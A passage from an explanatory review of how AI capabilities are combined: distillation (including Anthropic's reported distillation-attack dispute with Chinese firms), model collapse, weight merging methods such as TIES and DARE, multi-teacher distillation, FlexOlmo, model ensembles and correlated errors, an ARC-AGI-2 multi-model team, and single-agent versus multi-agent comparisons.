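Distillation has also caused disputes between companies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using it to copy the abilities of its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

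According to Anthropic, the accounts concentrated on what Claude did best: coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which would provide training text for a reasoning model. DeepSeek's accounts also had Claude grade answers against set criteria. On-policy distillation as described above requires the teacher's probabilities, which a customer who receives only text doesn't have, but such grades are a cruder substitute. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If that is accurate, a competitor can begin copying a new ability within a day.

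Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It is not a neutral source, because it sells Claude and uses the episode to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. It also acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate technique that AI companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) discussed where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's counts measure how much text the accounts collected, not how much the rival models improved from it.

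The effect might show up in how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months on its index of general capability; its earlier estimate was three months. The lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later findings of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

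We would expect a short lag if distillation worked well, but other causes would also produce one. Developers of open models read the same papers as everyone else, make their own discoveries and build on each other's published weights. A shortage of chips lengthens the lag. A four-month lag could therefore reflect a lot of copying and a severe chip shortage, or little copying and a mild shortage. Release dates also make the lag harder to measure, since a closed model may exist for months before its release.

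Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 shows how hard it is to separate the effect of distillation from that of better algorithms. On Epoch AI's figures, it came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with roughly one eleventh of the training computation, although Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Moonshot is one of the companies Anthropic accused, so distillation may have helped, but better algorithms could also explain the lower computation. To find out, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without a rival's outputs, or measure how the lag changes after a company blocks copying.

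Even if distillation explains the whole lag, copying by itself only brings followers closer to the leader. Copying raises the best available capability when a follower adds something of its own, or when pressure from followers makes the leader work faster.

### Training on model output again and again

If models increasingly learn from other models, their mistakes might accumulate. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) warned of model collapse, in which models gradually get worse as each generation trains on the previous one's output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this mainly to a steady loss of information about the real data. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of real text, and each new model trains on 1,000 words from the last. The chance that the word is missing from that sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model trained without the word won't produce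 it, so later generations can't recover it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that model collapse depends on throwing the real data away. In their experiments, models got worse when each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but did not collapse when the researchers kept the original data and added each new batch to it.

Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee a good model, however. If every generation adds as much synthetic text as there was real text at the start, real text makes up only a tenth of the total after nine generations. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites later work in which the accumulated synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. Other studies it reviews avoided collapse by keeping the synthetic share small, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* cites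 evidence that regularly adding new real data prevents collapse.

Damage can appear within a single generation. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-32B on its own unedited answers, which in theory should have changed nothing, but its ability to follow instructions declined at every practical learning rate. The lab suggests that each batch of answers differs slightly by chance from the model's usual behaviour, and these small deviations add up. On-policy distillation avoided the problem because the teacher stayed fixed, so training kept moving the student back towards the teacher's behaviour.

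Collapse is a problem for closed loops. Ordinary distillation isn't a closed loop, because the teacher provides information that the student lacks. Copies that trained only on each other's writing would be much closer to one. Deployed copies can avoid this if they also record real-world results, such as whether a program ran or a customer returned the product.

### When a student can surpass its teacher

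Both losses above are lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so matching alone gives no reason to expect a better student. All of the students in Dubiński and colleagues' work performed worse than their teachers. For a student to surpass its teacher, the developer or the student has to add something that the teacher's ordinary answers lack.

Selection is one way a student model might surpass its teacher. A teacher that solves a problem in 30% of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 97% of the time. If a developer can check the answers and trains the student only on correct ones, the student may learn to solve such problems on its first try. It would then beat the teacher's single attempts, though perhaps not the teacher with ten attempts and the same checker. Problems the teacher never solves yield no correct answers for the student to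 learn from.

A developer can also give the teacher extra help. In self-distillation, a model that can see the solution to a problem teaches a copy of itself that can't. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that this harmed performance on long reasoning tasks, even though it seems a natural route to self-improvement. Across five models and three mathematics competitions, accuracy fell by as much as 17% relative to its starting level.

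Pooling is more promising when the student already has knowledge that its teacher lacks. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and general chat. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher, on chat prompts unrelated to the company. The student's instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and its company knowledge score rose further, to 41%. It now scored more than twice as high as its teacher on company knowledge and almost as high on following instructions. A developer can try to build such combinations on purpose by using several specialised teachers.

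## Merging several specialised models into one

A developer with one model that is good at mathematics and another that is good at coding can merge the two models' weights, which needs no further training, or distil both into a third model by training it on their outputs. Hobbyists made weight merging popular, and several companies now distil groups of specialised models into their flagship models.

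### Arithmetic on weights

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the task vector, the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and its weights before:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights in a fixed order, so τ is a long list of changes, one for each weight. To merge *k* specialists, a developer scales their task vectors and adds them to the base:

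θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λ_kτ_k

Each λ sets the weight given to one specialist. If every λ is 1/*k*, the result is the plain average of the specialists, the same formula as for Hinton's pooled copies. However, machines that share a training run combine their changes after every small step, whereas a merge combines them once, after the specialists have diverged.

The paper found that adding task vectors could produce a model that was good at all the tasks, and sometimes better at a task than the model fine-tuned on that task alone. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) partially explains why adding weights can add skills. Each layer of a model turns its input into a list of numbers, called features, and passes them to the next layer. In a model with two task vectors added, the features are approximately the sum of those in two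 models with one task vector each, so later layers receive something close to what both of those models would have given them.

### Interference

Suppose a base model has only two weights, 0.50 and 0.20. Training on mathematics raises both, while training on coding raises one and lowers the other.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Change from mathematics training | +0.30 | +0.40 |
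| Change from coding training | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| Merge that averages the changes | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Merge that adds the changes in full | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| TIES merge | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Averaging puts the first weight between the two specialists' values, which will probably suit both. The changes to the second weight nearly cancel, leaving it at 0.25, close to its value before specialised training. If both skills depend on that weight, the merged model may lose much of both. Adding the changes in full doesn't solve this, and it pushes the first weight beyond its value in either specialist.

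*TIES-Merging* (2023) proposed a method for handling such conflicts, and *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) sets out its steps:

1. Set the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, on the assumption that they are noise.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes that have the same sign as the total, and add the scaled result to the base.

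The total for the second weight is 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10, so TIES keeps the mathematics change and discards the coding change. This stops the two changes from cancelling, but only mathematics benefits. TIES also removes small changes so that they don't dilute useful ones. If coding had moved a third weight by 0.30 and mathematics had moved it by a meaningless 0.02, plain averaging would cut the useful change to 0.16, while TIES would leave it at 0.30.

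A method called DARE drops a random share of each specialist's changes to the model's weights and scales up the rest to compensate. If it drops 90% and multiplies the remainder by ten, the expected change to each weight stays the same, but two specialists both alter a given weight only 1% of the time. This works when many of the changes are redundant. It tends to harm models that have had a lot of extra training, so the specialists with the most to contribute may be the hardest to merge.

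Like Hinton's averaging, all of these methods require each weight to have the same role in every model, which is roughly true if the specialists come from the same base model. Models from unrelated training runs have no common starting point to subtract, and they may have different numbers of weights.

### A Japanese mathematics model

In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI merged three models into one that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, 2024). One of the original models was good at Japanese, and the other two were good at mathematics in English. All three had 7 billion weights and came from the same base model, Mistral-7B. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

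The team searched for good merge settings with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries a batch of settings, varies the ones that work best and repeats. The algorithm adjusted how much of each parent model's task vector to keep and how much weight to give it. The team scored 1,000 trial merges on 1,069 practice problems, then tested the best merge on 250 other problems.

| Model | Test problems solved |
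|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% |
| First mathematics parent | 18.4% |
| Second mathematics parent | 30.0% |
| TIES merge with standard settings | 4.4% |
| TIES and DARE merge with standard settings | 35.2% |
| Best result from fine-tuning one parent on the practice problems | 43.2% |
| TIES and DARE merge with evolved settings | 52.0% |

Akiba and colleagues compared the models problem by problem and found synergy: the merged model solved some problems that all three parents had failed. Its 52.0% score alone doesn't prove this, because the parents would have covered 9.6 + 18.4 + 30.0 = 58% between them if they had solved entirely different problems. The synergy is easy to explain, since every problem required both Japanese and mathematics and no parent was strong in both. The marking rule probably made the effect larger, because a mathematics model that reached the right number by reasoning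 in English got no credit.

Merging the same parents produced a model worse than any of them with one set of settings and a much better one with another. The choice of parents also mattered. When the team added eight irrelevant models to the pool in a separate test, the score fell from 50.0% to 40.8%. Pooling everything is therefore a poor strategy unless someone can tell which contributions help. The search for good merges has since become more efficient. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next settings to try, finds merges of similar quality in far fewer trials.

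### Each extra specialist adds less

In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Gu and colleagues built 10,866 merged models to find out how the benefit of merging grows with the number of specialists. They trained nine specialists from each of seven sizes of Qwen2.5 base model, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Five specialised in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in coding. They merged different selections of specialists by four methods, including TIES and DARE, and measured each merged model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the test text better.

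The average loss closely followed a simple formula:

loss = *F*(*N*) + *A*(*N*) / (*k* + *b*)

*N* is the number of weights in the base model, and *k* is the number of specialists in the merge. *F* is the floor that the average loss approaches as the developer adds specialists. *A* determines how much adding them can lower the loss, and *b* is a small constant.

The benefit of adding specialists diminishes quickly. Adding one more specialist to a merge of *k* lowers the loss by *A* / [(*k* + *b*)(*k* + 1 + *b*)]. If *b* is zero, the second specialist lowers it by *A*/2 and the sixth by only *A*/30. In the measurements, merges of five specialists typically achieved 85% of the improvement available from all nine, and merges of six achieved 90%. In tests on two Llama models, benchmark scores flattened even sooner, after rising quickly up to about three specialists.

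Larger models gave better merges. With all nine specialists, the average loss was 0.739 for the smallest base model and 0.430 for the one with 32 billion weights. Much of this difference is probably because larger models predict text better anyway. But *A* also stayed flat or shrank as models grew, so a larger model needed no more specialists, and sometimes fewer, to get near its loss floor. The choice of merging method also mattered less. At 32 billion weights, the four methods differed by about 2% or less once a merge contained eight specialists.

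Wang and colleagues derive the formula from averaging. Each task vector has a part shared with the others and a part specific to that specialist. When a developer averages *k* task vectors, the shared part remains, while the variance of the specific parts falls in proportion to 1/*k*. Near a good set of weights, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from those weights, so the excess loss falls at the same rate as the variance.

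This makes the formula less encouraging for pooling than it first appears. As a developer adds specialists, an equally weighted merge converges on what they have in common. If only one specialist in 100 has a skill, that skill enters the merge at a hundredth of its original strength. The specialists in this experiment probably had a lot in common, because they all trained on solutions written by the same model, DeepSeek-R1. Specialists from a bank, a hospital and a game studio might have much less in common.

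The starting point also makes merging look better than it is. The tests across all nine fields start with a single specialist that wasn't trained for eight of them, so adding others naturally helps. The average curve doesn't show whether the merged model is better at coding than the coding specialist. Wang and colleagues did compare merging with fine-tuning one model on all the fields together, and found that merging performed nearly as well with a negligible amount of computing, which was its main advantage here.

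### Distilling specialists into one student

Developers face interference in ordinary training too, and Xiaomi calls it the see-saw effect in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). The company, best known for its phones, responded with a method in three stages:

1. Fine-tune the base model on millions of examples of good answers.
2. Train separate specialists by reinforcement learning, each on one area such as coding, web search or mathematics.
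3. Have a single student answer prompts from all the areas, while the specialist for each area grades the student's answers token by token.

The last stage is on-policy distillation with a different teacher for each kind of prompt. When the student writes token *y*, the training signal is

log [*p*_specialist(*y*) / *p*_student(*y*)] + α*R*

The first term favours tokens to which the specialist gives a higher probability than the student does. *R* depends on how good the finished answer is, and α sets how much *R* counts. Because of *R*, training can reinforce a successful answer that the specialist would have been unlikely to write. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) says of a later model, MiMo-V2.5, that this keeps the student from being limited by the ability of any single teacher. Xiaomi also used a frozen copy of that student as one of the teachers, to limit drift on prompts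 where the specialists would have pushed it towards unfamiliar outputs.

Weight-merging methods like TIES settle the conflict over each weight once, for all prompts. In distillation, the mathematics specialist grades only mathematics and the coding specialist only coding, and training looks for a set of weights that satisfies both. Such weights may exist even when averaging the two specialists' weights produces a useless model. Interference can still occur if training doesn't find them.

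Xiaomi's report compares the student with the best teacher on each test. These are six tests for which the best teacher was a separate specialist, with averages added:

| Test | Student before distillation | Best specialist | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025, competition mathematics | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
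| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench, conversation and tool use | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp, hard-to-find facts on the web | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Average | 71.7 | 77.4 | 76.8 |

On average, the student gained 89% as much as the specialists had. It beat the specialist on four tests, but by less than two points each time, and a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. On web search, it gained only about a third as much as the specialist, which was the only one of the six trained with ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

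On five other tests, no specialist did better than the student's starting point. Distillation raised the student's score on one set of difficult prompts by 4.1 points and lowered its creative writing score by 3.9. Xiaomi's results for web search and creative writing contradict its claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain.

DeepSeek relies on distillation even more heavily. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained its previous model by reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, and has now replaced that entire stage with distillation from more than ten specialists. The company says this avoids the performance loss that often comes with merging weights or mixing tasks. It also found that grading only the token the student wrote gave noisy results and often made training unstable, so it compares each specialist's probabilities with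 the student's across the whole vocabulary. Its software loads each specialist only when needed, so the number of specialists can grow almost without limit.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a newer Xiaomi approach that instead begins with one large run of reinforcement learning on coding, general, visual and cybersecurity tasks together. Distillation from several teachers follows, partly to add skills that are hard to check automatically, such as scientific research and developing long games. During the joint run, the larger V2.6 model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. The finished model scored 71.9, so adding the other skills did little harm to coding if the test settings were the same.

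The two companies' choices suggest that training specialists separately is one good way to avoid the see-saw effect, but may not be necessary if a developer can mix enough varied tasks in one run. Separate training also lets teams work independently and add a new specialist without restarting the others. Other developers use it too. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes distilling four specialists into one student, with each of the student's attempts assigned to a single specialist. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) mentions similar work on Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2. It notes that developers still have to decide which specialist is relevant, how much weight to give it and what to do when two specialists disagree. For example, a request to write a program that proves a theorem could go to either the coding or the mathematics specialist.

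### Joining parts from different owners

Xiaomi and DeepSeek each trained and controlled all of their own specialists. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, tried to combine parts from organisations that can't share their data. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which many layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Developers normally train the experts and the router together. FlexOlmo's procedure separates them:

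1. All the data owners start from the same public model and freeze its weights.
2. Each owner adds one new expert beside the public one and trains it on private data, together with a short list of numbers that describes the kind of text it suits.
3. Someone collects the new experts, places them side by side in one model and stacks their descriptions to form the router.

The frozen public expert gives the others a common reference point, so experts trained separately can work together. A shared base was not enough by itself, because when the team simply continued training a copy of the public model on each dataset, the copies drifted too far apart to merge well.

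The team trained seven experts on material such as news, code, academic papers and Reddit posts, which stood in for data that owners might not release. On average across 31 tests, the joined model scored 41% higher than the public model in relative terms, and 10.1% higher than earlier merging methods. It also beat a standard mixture of experts trained on the combined data with the same amount of computing.

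The public model had trained only on general web text, so much of the 41% gain probably comes from the new data. Part of the 10.1% gain may come from FlexOlmo's larger size. Averaging weights produces a model no larger than one of the models that went into it, whereas FlexOlmo keeps every expert's weights and grows with each contributor, up to 37 billion weights in these tests. But this also means that experts can't overwrite one another, and an owner who withdraws can have its expert removed along with everything the model learned from its data.

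On some tests, training on any one private dataset didn't improve on the public model, but combining several experts did. Shi and colleagues call this synergy and attribute it to the router, which can choose different experts for each token and at each layer. A router that sends each question to a single expert couldn't combine them this way.

FlexOlmo also removes part of the commercial obstacle to pooling. A hospital could contribute a model trained on its patient records without releasing the records. But a firm that contributed a model would still give its rivals the skills that model had learned.

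### Coverage, synergy and jumps

Xiaomi's figures mostly show that the student model retains the specialists' skills. It averages 76.8, compared with 77.4 if a perfect router sent each test to the best specialist. This is useful because users get nearly all the specialists' skills in one model without needing a router, but on average the student does no better than the specialists could together. Its small leads in mathematics and programming might come from combining skills or from the extra reward for good answers. A clearer test of whether skills combine would use tasks that need two specialties at once, such as a mathematical question whose data the model must first find on the web.

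The Japanese mathematics model and FlexOlmo are better evidence of synergy, because both succeeded where their parts had failed individually. The Japanese result is also the closest to a jump. The best parent solved 30.0% of the problems and the merged model solved 52.0%, after a search that involved no gradient training. We can't convert that 22-point gain into years of progress, because we don't have an earlier rate of progress on this test. GPT-4 had also already scored 78.8%, so the merged model didn't advance the best available capability.

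The scaling results suggest smooth progress rather than a sudden jump when the last missing skill is added. The second specialist brings the largest gain, and each later one adds less than the one before. However, Wang and colleagues averaged the loss over many selections of specialists, which could hide a few combinations that did unusually well. Loss can also change gradually while success at a long task changes abruptly.

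Merging specialists by distilling several teachers into one model seems to have contributed little to Xiaomi's biggest recent improvement. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 19.0 on DeepSWE and MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 71.9. The newer model had already reached 58.4 when its joint reinforcement learning began and 72.6 when it ended, and the distillation came after that.

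## Teams of models that combine their skills without retraining

Merging and distillation put several skills into one set of weights, whereas a team passes work between models and leaves each one unchanged. A team therefore needs no retraining and can include models whose owners keep the weights secret. Researchers at Google DeepMind have argued that a network of AI agents working together could show general intelligence before any single AI does.

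### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues call this outcome patchwork AGI. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. Their starting point is that a model may reason at PhD level on a hard problem and then fail an easy one. If agents have different gaps, a group can fill many of them. An agent passes a task to whichever agent has the most skill or the right tools for it. If none can do the whole task, the group splits it up, reframes it or works on it together. This also gets around limits on a single model, such as how much text it can read at once.

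The argument depends on agents having complementary skills. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to happen because the best general models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will want cheap specialists. Agents must also be able to find each other and exchange work. Two shared standards help with this: the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate. Tasks also have to reach the right agent. A central orchestrator could assign them, or agents might manage without one by borrowing or buying skills from one another. If a network filled some gaps by hiring humans for narrow or physical jobs but set all the goals itself, Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

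They leave open whether patchwork AGI would arrive gradually or, with a better orchestrator, suddenly. Much depends on how expensive it is to put agents to work. Companies that adopted electricity and computers had to reorganise first, and measured productivity suffered for a while before the large gains came. If agents are similarly hard to fit into a business, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come late. If common standards make agents almost effortless to adopt, the network could grow faster than the safety measures around it.

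Tomašev and colleagues would identify patchwork AGI as a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. This standard requires synergy, so it is much harder to meet than one that only requires the members' separate skills to cover many fields. Their argument is conceptual, so the evidence has to come from experiments on much smaller teams.

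### Coverage and selection

Suppose three solvers can each do half of a set of tasks. If their failures are independent, all three fail on 0.5³ = 12.5% of tasks, so together they cover 87.5%. If they all fail on the same tasks, they cover only 50%, and the second and third solvers add nothing.

The team also has to pick the right answer:

team's score = coverage × share of covered tasks on which it picks a right answer

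With coverage of 87.5%, a selector that succeeds on 80% of covered tasks gives the team a success rate of 70%. Picking an answer at random would give 50%, the same as one solver. That is 57% of the covered tasks, so a selector is useful only if it succeeds on more than 57% of them. This threshold rises as the solvers' failures overlap more. With coverage of 60%, the same selector would give the team a success rate of 48%, slightly worse than one solver.

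Majority voting is the simplest selector, but it doesn't improve accuracy for these three solvers. On exactly half of the tasks, at least two of them are right. Voting helps when each member is usually right. For example, three independent solvers with 82% accuracy each would reach 91%.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, derives a limit on all such methods. Let β be the share of tasks on which every model fails. No router, vote or other method that outputs one member's answer can score above 1 − β, so

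largest possible gain over the best model = (share the best model gets wrong) − β

On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the best of 15 models scored 85.0%, and all 15 were wrong on 3.0% of the questions. A system that picked the correct answer whenever at least one model gave it would therefore have scored 97.0%, 12 points more than the best model. That limit doesn't apply to a team that builds a new answer from parts of several, or that divides a task among its members.

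### Language models make similar mistakes

The independence assumption fails badly for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a second set of 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but accurate models also tended to share mistakes even when their companies and architectures differed. If that continues, combining models will help less as they improve.

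These figures measure how often two wrong models give the same wrong answer. Coverage depends on how often models fail together at all, and even perfect knowledge of every pair can't settle that. Take three solvers and four tasks, with each solver failing on two tasks and each pair failing together on one:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team, solvers that fail | none | A and B | A and C | B and C | 100% |
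| Second team, solvers that fail | A, B and C | A | B | C | 75% |

Every pair of models looks statistically independent in both teams, but the second team has a task that none of its models can do. Chen proved that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models fail together, and found the same pattern in practice. All 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

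Shared mistakes are especially harmful to voting because the wrong votes go to the same option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best model scored 90.5%, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, because the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about images. At least one model was right on 95.1% of the questions, but the best model scored 86.3% and a vote scored just 86.7%. Five of the 17 models came from one family, and on some questions related models outvoted the best model's correct answer.

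Shared evidence can cause shared errors too. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models vote on how bets on real events had turned out. Each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote could have been right 91% of the time, but it reached only 82.9%. The models often failed on the same question because the documents they had retrieved were ambiguous or misleading.

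Routing avoids the vote, but it has to predict which model will succeed. Chen tried four routers on a pool of 15 models. The best captured 9% of the possible gain, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and two did worse than always using the best model. The fourth, a language model that saw each question with a summary of every model's strengths, chose the same model every time. According to Chen, when strong models disagree, the question contains little information about which one will get it right. This is a problem for the patchwork hypothesis, which relies on tasks reaching the right agent. But these routers were choosing among general models on exam-style questions. It should be much easier to tell when a task needs an agent with access to company accounts, or one that can run code.

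Combining models from different families sometimes improves accuracy. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) found that a vote across model families scored 91.9% on legal questions, 4.7 points more than a vote among runs of the same model. Models from different families disagreed on 17.5% of questions, compared with 11.4% for models from the same family, so the mixed group's errors were more independent and a vote could correct more of them.

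### A team on ARC-AGI-2

The best-documented case of a team outperforming individual models comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after the same transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses.

Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a system that combined OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, announced its official result on 3 February 2026, when it led the verified leaderboard:

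| System | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Land's team | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro inside a refinement system by Poetiq | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think preview | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |

Land describes the 54.0% as the score of a standalone Google model, but the leaderboard credits it to another developer, Poetiq, which built a system around Gemini. Google's best entry without outside scaffolding, Deep Think, scored 45.1%. The strongest model in Land's system was GPT-5.2. The system scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 alone and cost about 20 times as much, though failed calls to OpenAI's servers probably inflated the official bill. In Land's own run on public puzzles, the system solved 76.1% at $19.69 per puzzle.

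First, the models independently produce up to 29 candidate answers. Some read the grids as text, some look at a picture of them, and some write a program that performs the transformation. If the early candidates agree, the system skips the rest to save money. Then three copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads the full reasoning behind the candidates and picks two answers, and a points system combines their choices.

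The public run had 167 test grids, because some puzzles have more than one. At least one candidate was right on 144 of them (86%), and the judges picked a right answer on 127 of those 144 (88%), so the team lost 17 grids in selection. A vote among the candidates would have picked a right answer on seven fewer grids than the judges did. On one grid, the judges picked the only correct candidate even though twelve others agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another. Judging accounted for only 13% of the cost.

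The judges could also write new answers. They did so 17 times in the whole run and gained only one grid, which all 29 candidates had got wrong. That puzzle involved rooms, arrows and recolouring, and different candidates had understood different parts of it. This was real synergy, but nearly all of the team's success came from coverage and selection.

It is also unclear how much using models from three companies helped. Some of the 20-point gain would probably have remained without Gemini and Claude. GPT-5.2 wrote 21 of the 29 candidates, Gemini seven and Claude one, and much of the variety came from presenting the same puzzle in different ways. On a puzzle that resembled a magnifying lens, seven of the ten picture-based attempts were correct, compared with one of the eight text attempts and none of the eleven programs. Land never ran the system with one model removed, because a full run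 cost about $2,400, and didn't compare it with 29 attempts by GPT-5.2 alone. The headline scores also come from single runs.

In Land's failed experiments, giving a solver hints from an earlier attempt made the candidates more alike and hurt performance, and so did dividing the reasoning into fixed stages. Judge models from three different companies did worse than three copies of GPT-5.2. In this case, the solvers did best when they worked separately and one strong model compared the results.

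The team's lead ended quickly: on 12 February, nine days after the announcement and about two months after Land had submitted the team's system, a single Google system reportedly scored 84.6%. The Google system may make many attempts internally, so its score doesn't show that one pass through one model beat the team. Land had expected the gap to narrow as models improved, though the same method should also work better with stronger models.

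### One agent against a team

Land's comparison leaves the amount of computing uncontrolled. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to control for it in 260 experiments with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave single agents and teams the same tools and instructions, and let the single agent take more steps to make up for having no teammates. The teams came in four designs:

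- Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs together without checking them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents discuss the task with each other.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct discussion.

The results depended heavily on the task. These are average success rates, with a few calculated from the reported percentage changes:

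| Task | One agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Repairs to real software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Across all the tasks and designs, the average change from using a team was −0.3%. Financial analysis gained most because it divides naturally. One agent can study regulation and news while a second reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. To make an object in Minecraft, an agent may only need to look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although both were already easy to see, and only the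 third agent did anything useful. The agents spent effort on messages to each other that a single agent would have spent on the task.

Teams also used more tokens than a single agent, from 1.6 times as many for independent agents to 6.2 times as many for hybrid teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in web development, total token use kept rising as the team grew, although the number of tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose.

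Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their results include exceptions. Decentralised teams outperformed a single agent that completed 63% of office tasks, while centralised teams did worse than a single agent that completed only 34% of command-line tasks. The 45% figure is a rough guide, because their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in new data. For software repair and command-line work, they tested only 20 tasks per configuration.

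A more serious limit for our purposes is that the main experiments mostly test whether dividing a job among similar agents helps, because they paired each of the nine models with each design. The patchwork hypothesis concerns agents with different skills, data and tools, and such agents should have more to gain from each other.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled computing more tightly by fixing the number of tokens available for reasoning. On questions that require linking several facts, one agent matched or beat all five kinds of team at every budget except the smallest. With 500 reasoning tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, a team that debated averaged 38.0%, and a team that worked in sequence averaged 37.6%. With 100 tokens, the debating team scored 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela say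 that neither approach could do much useful reasoning at that length.

They also found that teams can appear better than they are because they reason more than the single model they are compared with. A single call to Google's Gemini 2.5 models tended to stop reasoning well short of its budget, whereas a team made several calls and so produced more visible reasoning under the same nominal limit. Some reported advantages of teams may come from this extra reasoning.

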